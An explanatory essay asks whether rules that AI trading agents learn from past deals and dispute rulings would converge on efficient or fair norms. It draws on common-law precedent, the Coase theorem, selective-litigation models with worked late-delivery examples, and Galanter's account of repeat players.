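# Can norms learned from accumulated AI agent interactions converge on good rules?

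## What would it mean for AI agents to learn rules from past deals?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal for someone over many steps and with little supervision. It can search, write messages, negotiate and pay. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Companies already use agents to trade. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents negotiated on behalf of the company's employees.

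Agents that bargain leave a record of their messages, the deal they reached, what happened afterwards and, if they had a dispute, the ruling on who was right. Later agents can learn from these records how such deals usually go. What they learn may become norms, which are rules of conduct that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow, even if the rules are unwritten.

Human societies have long made rules this way. Merchants' customs grew out of repeated dealing, and English and American judges built much of the law of contracts and accidents case by case. Economists and lawyers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether rules made this way tend to become good ones.

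### From one late delivery to a rule

Suppose, for example, that a seller supplies machine parts that a buyer needs for its production line. The buyer's expected loss from late delivery is 10 per deal (the size of the loss multiplied by its chance). The seller can prevent lateness for 4, say by booking a better carrier. The buyer can avoid the whole loss for 7, say by keeping spare parts in stock.

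A seller who has to pay for lateness will spend 4 to avoid paying 10, while a buyer who has to bear the loss will spend 7 to avoid losing 10. Either rule avoids the loss, but leaving it with the buyer wastes 3 on every deal.

Suppose two agents agree on a price and a delivery date, but their contract has no clause on lateness. The deal may or may not enter a case record, the store of deals, disputes and rulings from which later agents learn. Some of the technology for such records exists. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records that can show, in a dispute, what information each participant saw.

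Most deals go through without a dispute, but in this one the parts arrive late and the buyer's agent demands compensation. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent buys market data, the provider fails to deliver, and the agent sues or asks for a refund. It is unsettled who would hear such a case. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* warns that commercial systems still assume human participants whose identity and intent can be checked, though a draft Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol already exists. Suppose an arbitrator, human or artificial, takes the case and decides that the buyer must bear the loss because the seller never promised to cover it.

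Somebody then has to turn the ruling into a rule, and one ruling is consistent with many rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a bottle of ginger beer that had a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable to the person who drank the ginger beer and fell ill. That ruling could support a rule about beverages, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The late-delivery ruling could likewise cover only machine parts, all goods, or every loss that a contract doesn't mention.

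Later agents apply whichever version of the rule they have inferred. Buyers' agents start to budget 7 for spare stock, and sellers' agents stop booking the better carrier. Few buyers complain, because they have protected themselves. These deals enter the record too. After a while, the record holds one ruling and a hundred deals that agree with it because it shaped them. An agent would be wrong to count those deals as a hundred independent pieces of evidence, but the record may not show that they all stem from one ruling.

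### How a past deal reaches a later agent

The simplest method is retrieval, in which an agent with a new problem searches the record for similar cases and reads them before it acts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual way to do this. The system stores a summary of each past episode as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. For each new task, it fetches the *k* nearest episodes and adds them to the text the model reads. If *k* is five, a buyer's agent about to discuss lateness sees five old deals out of perhaps thousands. The similarity measure therefore determines which cases count as alike, which is part of a judge's job.

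An agent or its operator can also distill many cases into a general rule, such as "if the contract has no clause on lateness, the buyer bears the loss". *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) makes the same distinction between case-based memory, which stores episodes with little processing, and strategy-based memory, which stores only the general insight.

The designer decides how much evidence a distilled rule needs. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares three policies. Under the loosest, the agent appends a lesson from any single episode unchanged. Under the second, the agent uses one episode to write a structured rule with conditions, a recommended strategy and a confidence value, and replaces that rule if a different strategy emerges for the same conditions. Under the strictest, the agent writes a rule only after two episodes have produced the same strategy for the same conditions.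 The strategy does not need to have done well each time, so two deals that both copied the arbitrator's ruling would meet this requirement.

*Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) adds a check on results. Its system, SoPivot, compares how a social episode turns out after different choices and draws strategies from the comparison. It merges compatible strategies into general advice, then screens that advice by replaying the episodes it came from. This should catch advice that doesn't achieve its own aim. A strategy that helps sellers at buyers' expense could still pass, depending on how the replay is scored.

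The third route is further training on past deals. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the agent no longer needs to look anything up. What it learns depends on the data. In experiments on synthetic worlds, planning problems and computer code, *Internalized Experience* (2026) found that models trained on examples of a single depth (roughly, a single number of steps) tended to do better at that depth. If something similar holds for bargaining, an agent trained mostly on routine deals will handle them better than rare disputes.

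In practice, the routes differ in how easily an operator can remove a bad rule. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI memory, rates stores outside the model as strongest for tracing an item's source and deleting it, and memory inside the model as weakest for audit and deletion. An operator can delete a bad ruling from a database, or rewrite a distilled rule in a minute. But a habit learned through training is spread across the model's parameters, so there is no entry to delete, and removing it may take another round of training. Real agents will presumably combine all three routes, so deleting the ruling may leave the habit in place.

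### Precedent, the common law and default rules

In law, a precedent is a past decision that later deciders treat as a reason to decide similar cases the same way. The common law is the body of law that judges in England, the United States and some other countries have built up from precedents, as distinct from the statutes that legislatures pass.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on precedent distinguishes two kinds of authority that a past decision can have. A decision has theoretical authority if it is good evidence of the right answer, for instance because able judges heard full argument. It has practical authority if later courts must follow it because an earlier court decided it. The common law gives precedents a strong form of practical authority, because courts must follow even a decision that was wrong when it was made.

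A court with enough authority can overrule a precedent and replace it. Any court can distinguish a precedent, which means limiting it by finding a relevant difference in the new case. For example, a later arbitrator might hold that the buyer bears the loss *unless* the seller knew that the part was urgent. The old result stands, but the rule behind it is now narrower.

Retrieval, distillation and training do not by themselves determine whether an agent treats past deals as guidance or as binding. A model that reads five past deals may do either, depending on its instructions and its training. It has no formal power to overrule or distinguish a past deal unless someone designs one.

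A default rule applies when a deal does not provide otherwise. A well-known example comes from *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). The crank shaft of a flour mill in Gloucester broke in 1853, and the millers paid a carrier to deliver it as the pattern for a new one. The carrier's neglect delayed the delivery and kept the mill idle for several extra days, and a jury made the carrier pay for lost profits. The Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial and set the rule for it. The party who breaks a contract owes the losses that arise in the usual course of things, together with those that both parties could reasonably have foreseen when they made the contract. The lost profits did not qualify because most millers who send off a broken shaft would not have to stop work, since they might, for example, own a spare.

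The judges added that parties who know of special circumstances can write special terms, which makes the rule a default rather than a command. (The case report also says the millers' servant told the carrier's clerk that the mill had stopped, but the judges reasoned as if the carrier had known only that the shaft was broken and that its owners were millers.) Courts across the common law world have followed the rule ever since (Bebchuk and Shavell, 1991, *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract*), so a rule from one dispute has filled gaps in other people's contracts for more than 170 years.

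In *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, Schwartz and Scott count only a small set of such rules after centuries of cases, and explain that a default has to suit very different trades for many parties to accept it. An agent with a large record could in principle keep a separate default for every kind of deal, since it does not need to remember them the way a merchant or a judge does.

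### Two meanings of "good" and two of "converge"

Economists have two standard tests for whether one state of affairs beats another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* defines both. A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one person prefers the result and nobody prefers things as they were. It is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers and leave a Pareto improvement behind. They do not actually have to pay. The late-delivery example separates the two tests:

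| Rule | Seller's cost | Buyer's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer bears the loss and insures | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Seller is liable and prevents lateness, price unchanged | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Seller is liable and prevents lateness, price higher by 5 | −1 | 5 | 4 |

Making the seller liable at an unchanged price costs the seller 4 and saves the buyer 7. This change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test but fails the Pareto test. If the price also rises by 5, the seller gains 1 and the buyer gains 2, so the change passes both. In most of the theory of judge-made law, an efficient rule is the one with the lowest total cost (or largest total gain) to everyone affected, however they divide it. Seller liability is efficient here at either price because the total gain is 3 in both cases.

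Money is an awkward measure for this purpose. What people will pay depends on what they have, so adding up willingness to pay gives a rich person's mild preference more weight than a poor person's urgent need. Richard Posner, the American legal scholar who brought the economic analysis of law to a wide legal audience in the 1970s, claimed both that rules are efficient and that they ought to be, but the first claim doesn't establish the second.

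A rule is fair if somebody can defend how it splits gains and burdens, by appeal to need, desert, equality, consent or another principle. Efficiency often cannot settle that split. Any price rise between 4 and 7 leaves both sides better off than under the wasteful rule, and the total is 4 each time. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, observes that some of the most common gaps in contracts, including the price, are purely about division and so have no single most efficient term. The essay explores filling them with terms that favour the stronger party, as the parties' own bargain would have done. Such terms may be a reasonable guess at what the parties would have agreed, but that is a weak argument that they are just.

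"Converge" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a norm has become stable, so that almost all new deals follow it. It can also mean that the norm has settled on the right rule, which requires the rule to be good by some stated standard. A market in which every agent leaves the loss with the buyer has converged in the first sense, but it wastes 3 million over a million deals. Someone who measured only how much the agents agreed would count that market as a success.

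The efficient rule can also change. If better carriers become more expensive and prevention costs the seller 8, it is cheaper for the buyer to keep spare stock for 7, and seller liability wastes 1 per deal. Agents that had found the efficient rule would therefore need a way to notice that it was no longer efficient.

### Cheap bargaining and the starting rule

There is a respectable argument that none of this should matter much. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) considered a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a farmer's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping that steer costs $3 in damages. If not, the farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of it, and the cattle-raiser who keeps it gives up that payment. The steer costs $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size. The Coase theorem generalises this result. When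 rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people reach the outcome that maximises the value of production whoever the law gives the rights to, though the law still affects who pays whom.

Coase thought the assumption very unrealistic. People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. In the late-delivery example, a buyer who bears the loss could pay the seller 5 to prevent it, which gives the figures in the last row of the table. This side deal saves 3, so if arranging it costs more than that, nobody will bother and the wasteful rule will stay in force.

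AI agents might make such arrangements very cheap. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funding agency ARIA, writes that AI is collapsing these costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect savings on search, communication and contracting but also new frictions, such as congestion and obscured prices. They treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. If a side deal cost only 0.5, a bad default would waste 0.5 per deal instead of 3. But someone would have to propose the side deal, and an agent that has learned from a thousand cases that buyers bear this loss may never do so.

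Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* is the fullest statement of the hope. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them all day. If a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma, it must either pay a "clean air fee" for the diesel fumes or choose another route. Krier writes that governance "shifts from statute to thermostat", with noise limits and electricity rates adjusting as conditions change instead of waiting years for a council vote.

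Krier argues that markets need predictable rules, and that constantly renegotiating property rights would destroy the incentive to invest. Agents would therefore "likely converge on stable equilibria for most issues", because renegotiating takes substantial resources even for very capable machines. This is a reason to expect norms to settle, but it gives no reason to expect them to settle on the right rule, since the resources needed to renegotiate discourage agents from revisiting bad rules as well as good ones.

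Krier acknowledges that somebody has to decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Bargaining works from either starting point, but the choice determines who ends up richer, and that wealth affects which outcome the market reaches. A poor farmer who needs cash now may accept a low price from a rich factory for the right to pollute. Krier would start from the rights that centuries of court decisions have established and leave changes to democratic politics.

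The state also still has a role. If the truck's owner promises to pay the clean air fee and then refuses, a court has to enforce the promise. The court will sometimes have to settle a question that the agents' contract left open, and every later truck's agent will be able to read its answer. Krier has no theory of how such precedents would evolve.

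## Why might disputes weed out inefficient rules?

According to the common-law efficiency hypothesis, case-by-case decisions tend to produce efficient rules over time. Posner credited the judges, while others credited the people who sue. The second explanation matters more for AI agents because it could hold even if whoever decides the disputes neither knows nor cares which rule is efficient.

### Posner's judges

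Posner thought that judges tend toward efficient rules because they can achieve little else. A legislature can tax one group to pay another, but a judge, deciding one dispute at a time, cannot. Since judges can do little to change how the pie is divided, they "might as well concentrate on increasing its size", as Posner put it (quoted in Miceli, 2008, *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*). Judges are also fairly well protected from lobbyists and rarely have a personal stake in a case.

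Posner's evidence came from examining legal doctrines one at a time. A central example is negligence, the rule that someone who causes an accident pays for it only if they failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that reasonable care includes any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. In an example from Miceli (2010), *Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules*, spending $100 removes a one-in-four chance of a $500 loss. This saves $125 on average, so an injurer who doesn't spend it is negligent. If the loss is only $300, the precaution saves $75 on average, and an injurer who skips it isn't negligent. An injurer who wants only to keep their own costs down will make the efficient choice in both cases.

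One weakness of this method is that whether a doctrine looks efficient often depends on bargaining costs that nobody has measured. *Judge Made Law* (Rubin 1998) points out this problem, and a wrong guess about those costs can reverse the conclusion. Rubin adds that Posner's explanation ultimately rests on judges having a taste for efficiency, and economists dislike explaining behaviour by tastes. The evidence on judges is also mixed. *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process* (Depoorter and Rubin) reports that studies of American courts have found that judges' politics help predict their votes, more so on civil rights than on tax. Judges also make ordinary mistakes. In one experiment, a party's demand at a settlement conference pulled the judges' own estimates of the damages toward it.

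Even if the operator of an AI arbitrator instructed it to choose the efficient rule, the arbitrator would still have to find out that avoiding lateness costs the buyer 7 and the seller only 4, and each side would have a reason to exaggerate its cost.

### Litigants who change the law for their own reasons

Rubin had offered an explanation in 1977 that does not require judges of this kind. Most disputes settle, and a settlement leaves the legal rule as it was, so only cases that go to trial can change it. If disputes under inefficient rules go to trial more often, courts have more chances to overturn those rules. Economists call this selective litigation.

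The late-delivery example shows why this might happen. Suppose the rule is the bad one, under which the buyer bears the loss. Suppose also that the buyer and the seller each expect 100 more deals of this kind, mostly with other partners, so both care about the rule as well as the case. If the court makes sellers liable and prices stay the same, the buyer gains 7 on each future deal and the seller loses 4, for a total gain of 700 and a total loss of 400.

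Suppose a trial has an even chance of changing the rule. Compensation for this late delivery is worth the same to both sides, so it cancels out. The buyer's interest in the future is worth 350 and the seller's is worth 200. The buyer will give up the case for no less than 350 minus its trial costs, and the seller will pay no more than 200 plus its own. If a trial costs each side less than 75, no settlement satisfies both, and they go to court.

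Suppose instead that the good rule holds, so sellers are liable. Trying to overturn it would be worth 200 to a seller in expectation. But the buyer stands to lose 350, so it will give up more to avoid a trial than the seller expects to win, and they settle whatever a trial costs. The two situations differ because the bad rule wastes 3 on every future deal, and settling one dispute can't recover the waste on deals with other people.

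Rubin (1982), in *Common Law and Statute Law*, restates the result for different kinds of litigants. When both sides have a large interest in future cases, the law should move toward efficiency. When neither side does, nobody has a reason to litigate over the rule, so it stays as it is. When only one side does, precedents come to favour that side, whether or not this is efficient. Rubin's example of both sides having such an interest is car accidents. An insurance company is as likely to insure the victim in the next crash as the driver at fault, so it benefits from whichever rule makes crashes cheaper overall.

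George Priest, also writing in 1977, offered an explanation that does not require repeat players. In it, people go to trial because they disagree about who will win. Suppose the buyer puts its own chance at 60 per cent and the seller puts the buyer's chance at 40 per cent. The payouts they expect then differ by a fifth of the sum in dispute. If a trial costs the two sides 20 in total, they will fight only over sums above 100, because for smaller sums that difference is less than the cost of the trial. Priest argued that inefficient rules cause larger losses, so more of the disputes under them are big enough to go to trial.

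This explanation may apply better to people than to AI agents. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same case record could well predict the same result, and then they would settle even large disputes. Rubin's explanation works even when both sides agree about the odds.

Goodman (1978), in *An economic theory of the evolution of common law*, looked at what the parties spend once they are in court. The side that values a precedent more will spend more to win it, and an efficient precedent is worth more to the side it helps than an inefficient one is to the other side. In the example, buyers have 7 at stake per deal and sellers have 4. If we assume, for illustration, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. Buyers then win 7 cases in 11, or about 64 per cent, even if the judge knows nothing about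 efficiency.

### How much of the time the good rule holds

A small model combines these effects. Suppose there are only two possible rules, a good one and a bad one. Each year, somebody challenges the rule in force at trial with probability *a* if the rule is bad and *b* if it is good. Whoever decides the case chooses the good rule with probability *p*. Rubin and Priest give reasons to think that *a* is larger than *b*, and Goodman gives a reason to think that *p* is above one half.

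Let *x* be the share of the time that the good rule holds in the long run. For the good rule to give way, it has to be in force, face a challenge and lose, which happens at a rate of *x* × *b* × (1 − *p*). For the bad rule to give way, the rate is (1 − *x*) × *a* × *p*. In the long run the two rates must be equal, because the law can't switch one way more often than it switches back. Solving for *x* gives:

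*x* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.5, the good rule holds 0.10 / 0.15 of the time, or two thirds. The deciders in this case might as well be tossing a coin. The good rule still does better, because people challenge the bad rule twice as often. If *p* falls to 0.3, the share falls to 0.06 / 0.13, or 46 per cent. Only the ratio of the two challenge rates matters for the share:

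| Chance that deciders choose the good rule | Equal challenge rates | Twice as many challenges to the bad rule | Four times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 46% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 31% |

None of these shares is 100 per cent. *Can Litigation Improve the Law without the Help of Judges?* (Cooter and Kornhauser, 1980) reaches the same conclusion with a more elaborate model of the same type. When judges are unbiased, selective litigation increases the proportion of efficient rules, but some inefficient rules remain except under special conditions.

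Disputes don't weed out every bad rule, because good rules are also challenged in court and sometimes lose. If 100 jurisdictions are split evenly between a good rule and a bad one, courts might hear about 10 challenges to the bad rule and 5 to the good rule in a year. Even judges who decide at random would then replace the bad rule more often than the good one. As the good rule spreads, challenges to it become more common and challenges to the bad rule become rarer. Once two thirds of the jurisdictions have the good rule, courts hear equal numbers of each, and the improvement stops.

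Individual jurisdictions also keep switching rules, even as the overall proportions of good and bad rules converge. In any one jurisdiction, the good rule lasts 20 years on average before a court replaces it, and the bad rule lasts 10. A trader who has to plan around the rule may find these changes almost as annoying as a bad rule that stays in place.

### Biased deciders and the weight of precedent

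In Miceli's models, judges can favour one rule over another. If every judge favours the same rule, the law eventually consists entirely of that rule, provided that people sometimes challenge the other one. Selective litigation then affects only how long this takes. The law becomes efficient if the judges favour efficiency, as in Posner's theory, but the same process drives it away from efficiency if they favour something else.

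Between these extremes, selection and bias have opposing effects. Depoorter and Rubin summarise a condition from a 2009 article by Miceli, under which bias can block progress when the fraction of judges hostile to the efficient rule exceeds the chance that a litigated case involves an inefficient one. In the 100 jurisdictions, that chance starts at two thirds. If 70 per cent of the judges are hostile, their bias slightly outweighs the selection effect, so the good rule's share settles at 46 per cent instead of above half.

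Human judges differ from one another, so *p* is an average over many people. An arbitration service for AI agents might instead run every case on one model. If that model consistently leans one way, *p* will be close to 0 or 1, and which rules people choose to challenge will hardly matter.

Precedent seems at first to affect only the speed of legal change and not its direction, as Miceli concludes. Suppose that nine times out of ten, judges who would prefer the other rule follow the existing one anyway. Good and bad rules then both change a tenth as often, so their long-run shares stay the same. With *a* at 0.2, *b* at 0.1 and *p* at 0.5, a legal system without precedent closes half the distance to its long-run mixture in a little over four years, while one with precedent this strong takes about 46 years.

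However, this assumes that *a* and *b* don't depend on how strong precedent is, and there is a good reason to think they do.

### Do bad rules really cause more trials?

By 1998 Rubin had concluded that the evolutionary models, including his own, had failed to explain why the common law would be efficient, though he still thought they helped to show when it might be. The most important condition is that bad rules come to trial more often than good ones, and Miceli's 2008 paper shows how this condition can fail.

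Miceli considers accidents under two rules. Under strict liability the injurer pays for the harm, and under no liability the victim bears it. Suppose strict liability is the efficient rule because it makes injurers more careful. The no-liability rule then leads to more accidents and so more disputes, as Priest would expect. But victims know they will probably lose in court, so they are more willing to accept a small settlement.

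This effect can be large. In Miceli's model, the injurer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing exactly how much the victim lost, and victims with large losses refuse it and go to trial. Suppose losses range evenly from 0 to 100, a trial costs the two sides 20 in total, and half the judges favour each rule. Suppose also that judges who dislike the existing rule still follow it half the time. Victims then win 75 per cent of trials under strict liability and 25 per cent under no liability. As a result, 73 per cent of accidents lead to a trial under strict liability, but only 20 per cent do under no liability. If strict liability is the good rule, it would therefore produce more trials even if no liability tripled the number of accidents.

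The same example undermines the conclusion about precedent, because stronger precedent changes the direction of the law as well as its speed. If judges ignored precedent, victims would win half their trials under either rule, and the trial rates would be equal. If judges who dislike the existing rule follow it 60 per cent of the time, a victim under no liability has only a one-in-five chance of winning at trial. Every victim then accepts the small offer, and nobody takes the no-liability rule to trial. Cases under strict liability still go to trial, where judges sometimes overturn the rule, so in the long run it disappears.

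A bad rule may also cause few disputes because people have adapted to it. Buyers who keep spare parts in stock have nothing to sue about when a delivery is late, so the waste of 3 per deal never reaches an arbitrator. A buyer who wanted to challenge the rule would first have to suffer a loss from it, perhaps by going without spares on purpose. (This is part of a wider objection by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, that judges see a biased sample of cases under whatever rules exist.)

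Selective litigation has some merit even here, because it favours rules that keep people out of court. Trials are expensive, and Miceli includes their cost in the total that an efficient rule should minimise. But a rule can keep people out of court either because it works well or because it gives victims no hope of winning, and we can't tell which from the number of trials alone.

### Costs that the litigants don't pay

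The theory also requires the litigants' own costs to track the total cost. Suppose the better carrier's trucks emit fumes that do 5 worth of harm per deal to households along the route. Seller liability now costs 9 in all (4 for the carrier and 5 for the fumes), while leaving the loss with the buyer costs 7, so the efficient rule has changed. But the buyer still compares 7 with nothing, and the seller still compares 4 with nothing. Rubin's calculation is therefore unchanged, and the buyer still goes to court and seller liability survives, even though it is now the more expensive rule.

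The households could bring their own case if the law let them, but each loses very little per deal. The same difficulty can arise between buyers and sellers. Rubin's (1982) argument requires each litigant to represent everyone who will be on the same side in future disputes. A buyer with a tenth of the market considers only its own tenth of what all buyers would gain, so a seller with a larger share may outspend it even when the rule is wasteful.

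### Agents that contract around a bad rule

Rubin says the form of the law is "almost irrelevant" where courts enforce the terms that parties write for themselves. This is Coase's argument again, and it is a problem for the selection theory. When parties can easily contract around a bad rule, they avoid most of the harm it does and so lose their reason to challenge it.

If the side deal costs only 0.5 to arrange, as in the earlier example, the joint benefit of a trial falls from 150 to 25, assuming 100 future deals and an even chance that the trial changes the rule. The parties will then go to court only if a trial costs each of them less than 12.50, instead of less than 75.

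Whether this is bad depends on who can make the side deal. Suppose that without side deals, the bad rule would hold a third of the time, as in the first calculation above, and waste an average of 1 per deal. Now suppose that with side deals, people challenge the bad rule no more often than the good one. If *p* is still 0.5, the bad rule holds half the time but wastes an average of only 0.25 per deal, so the traders are better off even though the law is worse.

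That is true only of the traders whose agents know to propose the side deal. An agent that always accepts the default now wastes 1.5 per deal on average, up from 1, because the better-informed agents no longer try to get the rule changed for everyone. If the inattentive agents could copy the side deal from the case record, this problem would mostly go away, and the trade would have an efficient term without a court's help.

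AI may also make disputes cheaper. If the cost of arbitration falls as fast as the cost of writing a special term, challenging a rule that wastes only 0.5 may still be worthwhile. It is hard to predict which cost will fall faster.

The selection theory is therefore most useful where people affect one another without a contract, as when drivers collide. Two agents that have never dealt with each other can't agree in advance on who will pay for an accident. If each also expects that it could be on either side of the next one, Rubin's conditions are nearly met. Much of what AI agents do for their principals today is buying and selling, where the legal rule should matter least under the theory.

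### Why none of this makes rules fair

In Rubin's calculation, a case goes to trial when one side's gain from a new rule exceeds the other side's loss by enough to cover the cost of the trial. How the old rule divided gains and losses between them makes no difference. Suppose a default rule lets sellers keep a deposit of 5 whenever a buyer cancels, even if the cancellation cost the seller nothing, and the rule doesn't affect how often buyers cancel. Abolishing it would give buyers 5 per cancellation and cost sellers the same amount, so two equally matched repeat players would always settle. The rule would stay in force no matter how hard it was to justify.

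Goodman's account doesn't help the buyers either. Both sides have 5 at stake, so they spend the same amount and each wins half the time. A stake also affects the outcome only if the party can afford to fight for it. Losing a deposit might ruin a small workshop but barely affect a large supplier, yet if the supplier can pay for a better advocate, the precedent will probably favor the supplier.

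## What happens when one side has more at stake or a better agent?

Selective litigation pushes toward the efficient rule when buyers and sellers both expect many future disputes. Often only one of them does, as when a supplier sells machine parts on the same terms every week to customers who each buy once or twice.

### A regular seller against a one-off buyer

Suppose the seller in the late-delivery example still expects 100 more deals, but the buyer expects only one. The seller then has 400 at stake in the rule, and the buyer has 7. The other 99 buyers together have 693 at stake, but they aren't part of this dispute.

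If a trial has an even chance of changing the rule, the seller has 200 at stake in future sales and the buyer has 3.50. Under the bad rule, the seller will pay up to 200 plus its trial costs to avoid a trial, and the buyer will accept far less. They settle, so the rule stays in place and the next 100 buyers bear the loss. Under the good rule, the seller wants a trial. The buyer would have to offer nearly 200 to prevent one, and it won't pay that much to protect future buyers.

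The outcome depends on who expects 100 more deals and who expects one:

| Who deals often | Bad rule in force | Good rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | Trial if it costs each side less than 75 | Settlement |
| Only the buyer | Trial if it costs each side less than 174 | Settlement |
| Only the seller | Settlement | Trial if it costs each side less than 98 |
| Neither side | Trial if it costs each side less than 0.75 | Settlement |

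When only the seller deals often, nobody challenges the bad rule, so *a* in the earlier two-rule model is zero. The good rule then disappears in the long run even if deciders choose it nine times out of ten, because once it loses, nobody challenges the bad rule that replaces it. If a few stubborn buyers do challenge the bad rule, so that *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.2, and deciders are equally likely to choose either rule, the good rule holds 9 per cent of the time.

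The seller can also outspend the buyer in court. If the late parts cost this buyer 100, the buyer has 107 at stake, including the compensation, and the seller has 500 at stake. If their chances again follow Goodman's logic, the buyer wins about 18 per cent of the time.

When only buyers deal often, the same process protects the good rule, but only by luck. If prevention cost the seller 8, regular buyers would still keep seller liability in force, even though it would then be the wasteful rule. Rubin gives an example from the history of nuisance law, which covers harms such as smoke from a neighbour's land. In the early nineteenth century the parties were mostly landowners with similar interests, and victims could easily get a court order. By the end of the century most polluters were industrial firms facing individual victims, and precedents had come to favour the firms. Rubin grants that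 this may have been efficient, since people might have put up with the smoke for the sake of industry.

### Playing for the rule

Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) is the classic account of how regular litigants use their position. It contrasts repeat players, such as insurers and finance companies, with "one-shotters", such as accident victims and divorcing spouses. A repeat player usually writes the standard contract, knows the specialists, and can accept losing some cases because it is concerned with its overall result across many. It can also give up money in one case to get a better rule for later ones, so it settles disputes likely to set unfavorable precedent and litigates those likely to set favorable precedent. Galanter expects precedent to favor repeat players as a result, which could happen even if every judge were impartial.

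Galanter gives the example of American car dealers who sued manufacturers under a statute requiring good faith. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 on lawyers for a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted guidelines for the future. Dealers mostly wanted money. So the manufacturers fought when the facts were bad for the dealer and settled when they were good, and the courts saw a run of cases that suited the manufacturers.

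This strategy depends on later buyers not learning about earlier settlements. Galanter notes that settlements of car-injury claims had some value as precedents, because claimants' lawyers told one another about them. A case record for AI agents that included settlements could spread this information on a much larger scale, and if a seller paid off one buyer, the next buyer's agent could find out. Sellers would presumably respond by asking for confidentiality, and a one-off buyer would have little reason to refuse.

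A good rule doesn't help people who don't use it. After the law gave tenants in Detroit new defences against their landlords, tenants raised them in only 3 per cent of cases, and landlords got everything they asked for in 97 per cent. AI agents might help the weaker side a lot, since an agent that knows the defences can raise them at almost no cost.

Landes and Posner, in *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979), consider who would produce precedents if people had to buy them. A clear ruling is a public good because it helps everyone who later faces the same question, including people who paid nothing for it. A one-off buyer who fights the bad rule pays all its own trial costs but can expect 3.50 of the future benefit. Private judges face the same problem. Wanting a good reputation gives them reason to decide fairly, but they have little reason to explain their decisions, because the explanations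 would help rival judges and future parties for free. An AI arbitrator can write out its reasons at almost no cost, but the company that runs it may still prefer to keep them for paying customers.

### Who wins in court

Researchers have often tested the simplest version of Galanter's claim, that stronger parties win more often. Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, examined 5,904 cases from sixteen American state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Stronger parties, especially the larger government bodies, had an advantage, but it was usually small. Farole (1999), in *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, reports that weaker parties' net disadvantage in the 1987 study was less than 5 or 6 per cent on many measures. Farole also reports that across American studies generally, governments have done better than businesses, and businesses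 better than individuals.

Part of the gap seems to come from legal representation. Szmer, Songer and colleagues (2016), in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, found that repeat players hire better lawyers, who independently add to their success. Nelson and Epstein found that lawyers who have experience at the US Supreme Court are more likely to win there than first-timers. But Bloomberg Government's *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can't Win Them All* describes the edge that top advocates give their clients as slight. The court can also contribute to the gap. *Party Capability versus Court Preference*, by Chen, Huang and Lin, found that higher-status parties in Taiwan had stronger lawyers and won more often, but that the Supreme Court's choice of which appeals to hear played an important part.

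I expect win rates to understate the effect on rules, because a supplier that already has a favourable rule can settle most disputes under it cheaply, and the few that reach an appeal court may be close calls. But win rates could also overstate the effect, because wealthy parties may bring better cases. A party's win rate can look ordinary even when it is very selective about which cases it appeals. Galanter reports that the US government's lawyers took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 per cent of the appeals it brought, barely more than the two thirds that appellants won overall.

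 When its opponents appealed, however, it still won 56 per cent of the time, although parties in that position usually lose.

### Organising the scattered side

If the 100 one-off buyers could act together, they would have 700 at stake against the seller's 400, which restores the situation where both sides deal often. A class action does roughly this by combining many people's similar claims in one lawsuit. Galanter points out that it also raises the stakes so far that the repeat player can no longer accept a loss in one case for the sake of better results over many.

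But somebody has to organise the class. If a trial costs the group 20, each buyer can expect a net gain of 3.30, so organising has to cost less than that per buyer. Each buyer would also get the better rule without joining. AI agents might greatly lower the cost of organising, since an agent could find others with the same complaint and sign its principal up within seconds.

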